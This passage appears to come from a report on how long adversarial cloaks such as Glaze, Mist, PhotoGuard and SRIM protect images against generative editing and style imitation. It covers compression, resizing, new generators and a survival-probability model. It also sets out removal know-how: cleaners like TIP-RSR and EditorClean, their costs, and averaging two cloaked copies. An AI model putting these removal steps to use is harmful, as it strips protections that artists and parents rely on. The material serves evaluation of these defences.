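Making changes more visible does not ensure that they survive either, as the removal of Glaze 2.0's more conspicuous changes showed. The changes most likely to last are broad and resemble something the artist might have painted. Dense brushwork can accommodate them. Flat-coloured work such as cartoons fares worst, since it shows broad changes most clearly and is also the easiest to clean.

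## How long a published perturbation can be relied on

The cloak on a picture that an illustrator has posted can stop working in four ways. A website may recompress or shrink the file, somebody may clean it on purpose, people may switch to generators that the cloak does not affect, or somebody may study the cloaking tool and build a remover for everything it has produced. Recompressing or shrinking the file can weaken the cloak within minutes of posting. The other three may take years, but they also expose pictures that the artist posted long ago.

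### Ordinary handling

Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested eight protections on 100 celebrity portraits. Four were meant to stop an editor from changing the face, and four to stop a program from making a video of the person talking. The protected portraits went through two routine steps, JPEG compression at quality 75 and then shrinking to half the width and height. Sharing a screenshot can have a similar effect. The table gives the SSIM between each program's output from a protected portrait and its output from the untouched original, so a low score means the protection worked.

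| Protection | Meant to stop | As published | After JPEG and shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | Editing | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| DF-RAP | Editing | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FaceShield | Editing | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Editing | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| AdvDM (a variant) | Talking video | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Mist | Talking video | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| PhotoGuard | Talking video | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Silencer-I | Talking video | 0.47 | 0.70 |

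Sun and colleagues conclude that these protections can fail in everyday use and give people a false sense of security. The evidence is strongest for DF-RAP, which was designed to withstand the compression that social networks apply but lost most of its effect when images were shrunk afterward. The video cloaks also weakened, and the errors they cause in lip movement fell by about half. But FaceLock kept most of its effect, and Anti-Forgery and FaceShield had little effect on the editors to begin with. Shrinking a portrait also changes the generator's output, so a score below 1 does not measure how much protection was left.

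*Purify Once, Edit Freely* gives a fairer comparison by reporting results for unprotected pictures compressed with JPEG. Its fidelity score, in decibels, measures how closely an edit matches the edit of the untouched picture, and higher is closer. Compressed but unprotected pictures scored 22.2. Pictures protected by PhotoGuard at 16/255 scored 14.7 before compression and 16.4 after, so most of the protection against editing survived. At 8/255, compression raised the score from 16.1 to 18.4.

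Protection against style imitation was much more fragile. In another test, the imitator used textual inversion on works by three artists, cloaked at 8/255. When Mist had protected the originals, an automatic classifier recognised the style in 1% of the generated pictures. JPEG compression raised this to 90%, compared with almost 100% for unprotected art. With PhotoGuard, compression raised recognition from 12% to 92%.

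*PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) reached the more reassuring conclusion that routine processing alone generally does not cancel protection. The study measured how well a recognition network's description of a picture matched its description of the original, and counted a lower match as protection. PhotoGuard lowered the match by 0.10. After JPEG compression at quality 50, protected pictures still matched less well than unprotected ones, by 0.085. The perturbation therefore survives compression and still affects a recogniser, but this measure does not show whether an editor given the compressed picture would still fail.

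Resizing is a bigger problem for photographs from modern phones. An editor usually shrinks a 12-megapixel photo to about one megapixel before working on it, which removes every pattern too fine for the smaller grid. If a perturbation spreads its strength evenly over all patterns, shrinking the width and height by a factor of s leaves 1/s² of its total squared change, or about a twelfth in this example.

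In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) recomputed older cloaks for the editor FLUX.2-klein and tested them on 160 large photos with a budget of 4/255. They scored each cloak by the LPIPS between edits of the protected and unprotected photos, with higher scores meaning more protection.

| Cloak | Photo shrunk 2 times | Photo shrunk 8 times |
|---|---|---|
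| Mist, computed on a one-megapixel copy | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Mist, averaged over random sizes | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| SRIM, their own method | 0.46 | 0.47 |

SRIM optimizes the cloak for several image sizes that an editor might use, focusing mostly on those where it is currently weakest. This is meant to avoid neglecting the largest and smallest sizes, as averaging over sizes does. But JPEG compression at quality 75 cut SRIM's lowest score from 0.40 to 0.15. SRIM's cloak is also easier to see than Mist's at the same budget, with an LPIPS of 0.21 against 0.15 when both photos are shrunk to one megapixel.

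Designers have tested some kinds of handling far more than others. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) lists earlier studies of cloaks against face forgery. Six of them tested JPEG compression and one tested resizing. According to the Glaze website, screenshots, cropping, resizing and compression do not break Glaze. None of the tests above included Glaze, but Cao and colleagues' rebuilt version lost about half its effect after heavy JPEG compression, and about half when images were instead shrunk and enlarged.

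### Deliberate removal

Someone trying to remove a cloak can do more than a website does by accident, and doing so now takes little computing time. Sun and colleagues built a cleaner, TIP-RSR, that applies JPEG compression and shrinking, restores detail with two existing programs, one for the face and one for the rest of the picture, and then blends a fifth of the protected face back in. It needs no training and takes about 1.3 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card, compared with 17 seconds for DiffPure. Against Silencer-I, the talking videos scored 0.71 on SSIM after this cleaning, hardly more than the 0.70 after JPEG and shrinking alone. Restoring detail mainly made the videos look better, lowering FID from 78 to 42 (lower is better).

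EditorClean, the diffusion-based cleaner from *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, takes about a minute per picture. Training it took only about 2,000 public pictures and four hours on one graphics card. After cleaning, unprotected pictures scored 19.6 decibels. Pictures protected by AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, two recent cloaks against editing, scored 19.4 and 19.3, so almost none of their protection remained. Pictures protected by PhotoGuard scored 17.5, so they kept a little more.

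The computing time needed may deter a company that wants the best cleaning for every picture, but it hardly matters to someone imitating one illustrator. The imitator might need 20 pictures, which take under half a minute with the faster cleaner and 20 minutes with the slower one. A company cleaning 600 million pictures would need about 24 years on one graphics card with the faster cleaner, or nine days on 1,000 cards. With the slower one, 1,000 cards would take more than a year. The faster cleaner's time comes from portraits, and textured art might need slower cleaning.

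### New generators

A cloak can also stop working when people switch generators. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* tested cloaks computed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that they worked about as well on version 2.0. Edits of pictures protected by PhotoGuard scored 14.7 decibels on version 1.5 and 14.2 on version 2.0, where a lower score means more protection. But Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro all edited the protected pictures about as well as clean ones. The evidence for those five editors is a few sample pictures without scores, so it can't rule out a small remaining effect.

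Cloaks can work on newer editors if the protector recomputes them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* computed cloaks against Step1X-Edit with three older methods, and the edits came out badly distorted. SRIM's cloaks, computed against the encoder that three FLUX.2 editors share, worked on all three, including one whose denoiser is eight times larger than the smallest. A cloak computed against an encoder may therefore last as long as people use editors with that encoder. Recomputing helps only pictures that the artist has not yet published, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued about face recognition.

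Version 2 of Glaze gave more protection against newer models such as Stable Diffusion XL, according to VentureBeat's *Glaze 2 new version of anti AI scraping tool for artists launches*. The Glaze website says the tool does little for styles that a base model has already been trained on, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime. If the next base model learns an illustrator's style from her uncloaked pictures, cloaking new ones may not help her.

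### A tool that anyone can study

The Glaze team offers the program for free but does not publish its source code, to make attacks harder to design. This protects less than it seems to, since anyone can run the program and train a remover like LightShed on its output. The University of Cambridge (2025) put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million.

Running both Glaze and Nightshade may add less protection than an artist expects. According to the Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, Nightshade uses the same models as Glaze, so a weakness related to those models could affect both tools.

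In late 2026, the Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page offered version 2.2 for Windows, with support for newer graphics cards. The last change it announced against an attack was in version 2.1, which followed the noisy upscaling method of June 2024. Sanative AI's *Sanative Anti-AI Watermarking* lets users choose how much noise to add to each picture and invites them to apply it again whenever its algorithms improve. Following that advice can help an imitator who has saved two differently cloaked versions of a picture, because averaging them halves both perturbations.

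### The case for imperfect tools

Critics argue that artists would be safer without a protection that cannot last. Hönig and colleagues concluded in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that popular tools give "a false sense of security". They add that internet archives may keep the old version of a picture. One effective removal method therefore exposes every copy that relied on the broken tool, and the artist may never find out.

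The Glaze team has said from the start that its protection is not permanent, but argues that artists suffer harm every day and that a tool can do a lot of good before somebody breaks it. An imitator who cleans off the protection also loses some picture quality. DailyAI quotes the team as saying that Nightshade is meant to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until buying licences makes sense.

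Artists also have few other options. Scientific American described them as scrambling to protect their work on their own while courts decide whether training on it is legal. In June 2026, the actor Cate Blanchett's non-profit RSL Media launched a newer option, the Human Consent Registry. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness* that people in the United States and the European Union can use it to record how AI systems may use their identity. Unlike a cloak, the registry works only if AI companies consult it and respect the answers.

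The makers of protective perturbations have the better case when an artist must show her work online anyway. Perturbing a picture takes some computing time and slightly lowers its quality, but it stops imitators who do not clean their files. For anyone who would otherwise keep a picture private, the critics are more persuasive. A parent who posts a child's portrait because a cloak seems to make it safe depends on that cloak for years, and cannot withdraw the picture once others have saved it.

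### Five years at 20% a year

A simple calculation shows what relying on a cloak for years involves. Suppose that each cloak has a 20% chance of being defeated in any year, that this chance never changes, and that each cloak's fate is independent of the others. The share that still hold after n years is then

0.8ⁿ

On this estimate, a cloaked picture has an 80% chance of still being protected after one year, 33% after five and 11% after ten. An artist with 30 cloaked pictures could expect about ten to be protected after five years.

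The weakest assumption is independence. If the 20% is instead the yearly chance that somebody releases a remover that works on all the cloaks, ten pictures are still protected after five years on average, but there is a 33% chance that all 30 are and a 67% chance that none are.

A mixture is more realistic. Suppose that each year there is a 15% chance of a universal remover appearing and about a 6% chance of each cloak failing on its own. Each cloak's total risk is still about 20% a year. After five years, there is a 56% chance that the universal remover has appeared and no picture is protected. Otherwise, about 22 of the 30 pictures are still protected. The average of about ten protected pictures is far from both outcomes.

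An artist who uses two tools has the same problem. If either tool alone could stop imitation and the two failed independently, there would be a 55% chance that at least one still worked after five years. If the tools shared every weakness, the chance would be 33%, the same as with a single tool.

The 20% is only an assumption, and the history of Glaze suggests it is optimistic. Hönig and colleagues published noisy upscaling 15 months after the tool's release. If defeats occurred at random, on average once every 15 months, a cloak would have a 45% chance of surviving one year and about a 2% chance of surviving five. One tool is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and noisy upscaling did not defeat Glaze equally for every artist. The rate may also change because removers improve and people replace their generators.

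### What an honest claim would state

Sanative's website promises to protect artwork "from being stolen by AI". An artist can't tell from this which generators the tool was meant for or how resizing the file affects the protection. A useful claim would list the models used to compute and test the cloak, the handling and removal tools it survived, the date of the tests, and how visible the change is. It should report the worst result as well as the average, and compare both with results for unprotected pictures put through the same cleaning.

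Guo and colleagues report most of the figures needed to say when SRIM can be relied on. As of October 2026, their cloak works on three FLUX.2 editors when the editor shrinks the photo by a factor of 2 to 8. No colour value changes by more than 4/255, but some viewers may notice the change, since the LPIPS at one megapixel is 0.21. JPEG compression at quality 75 removes about three-fifths of the effect in the worst case, and adding noise of 8/255 before the compression removes about four-fifths. SRIM's public code helps anyone who wants to train a model to remove the cloak.

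A published perturbation's expected lifetime is hard to state honestly because it depends on models and removal tools that do not exist yet. Its maker can still say which events would end the protection, such as a new encoder in the editors it protects against, and set a date for the next test, so that people relying on it know when the last result is out of date.
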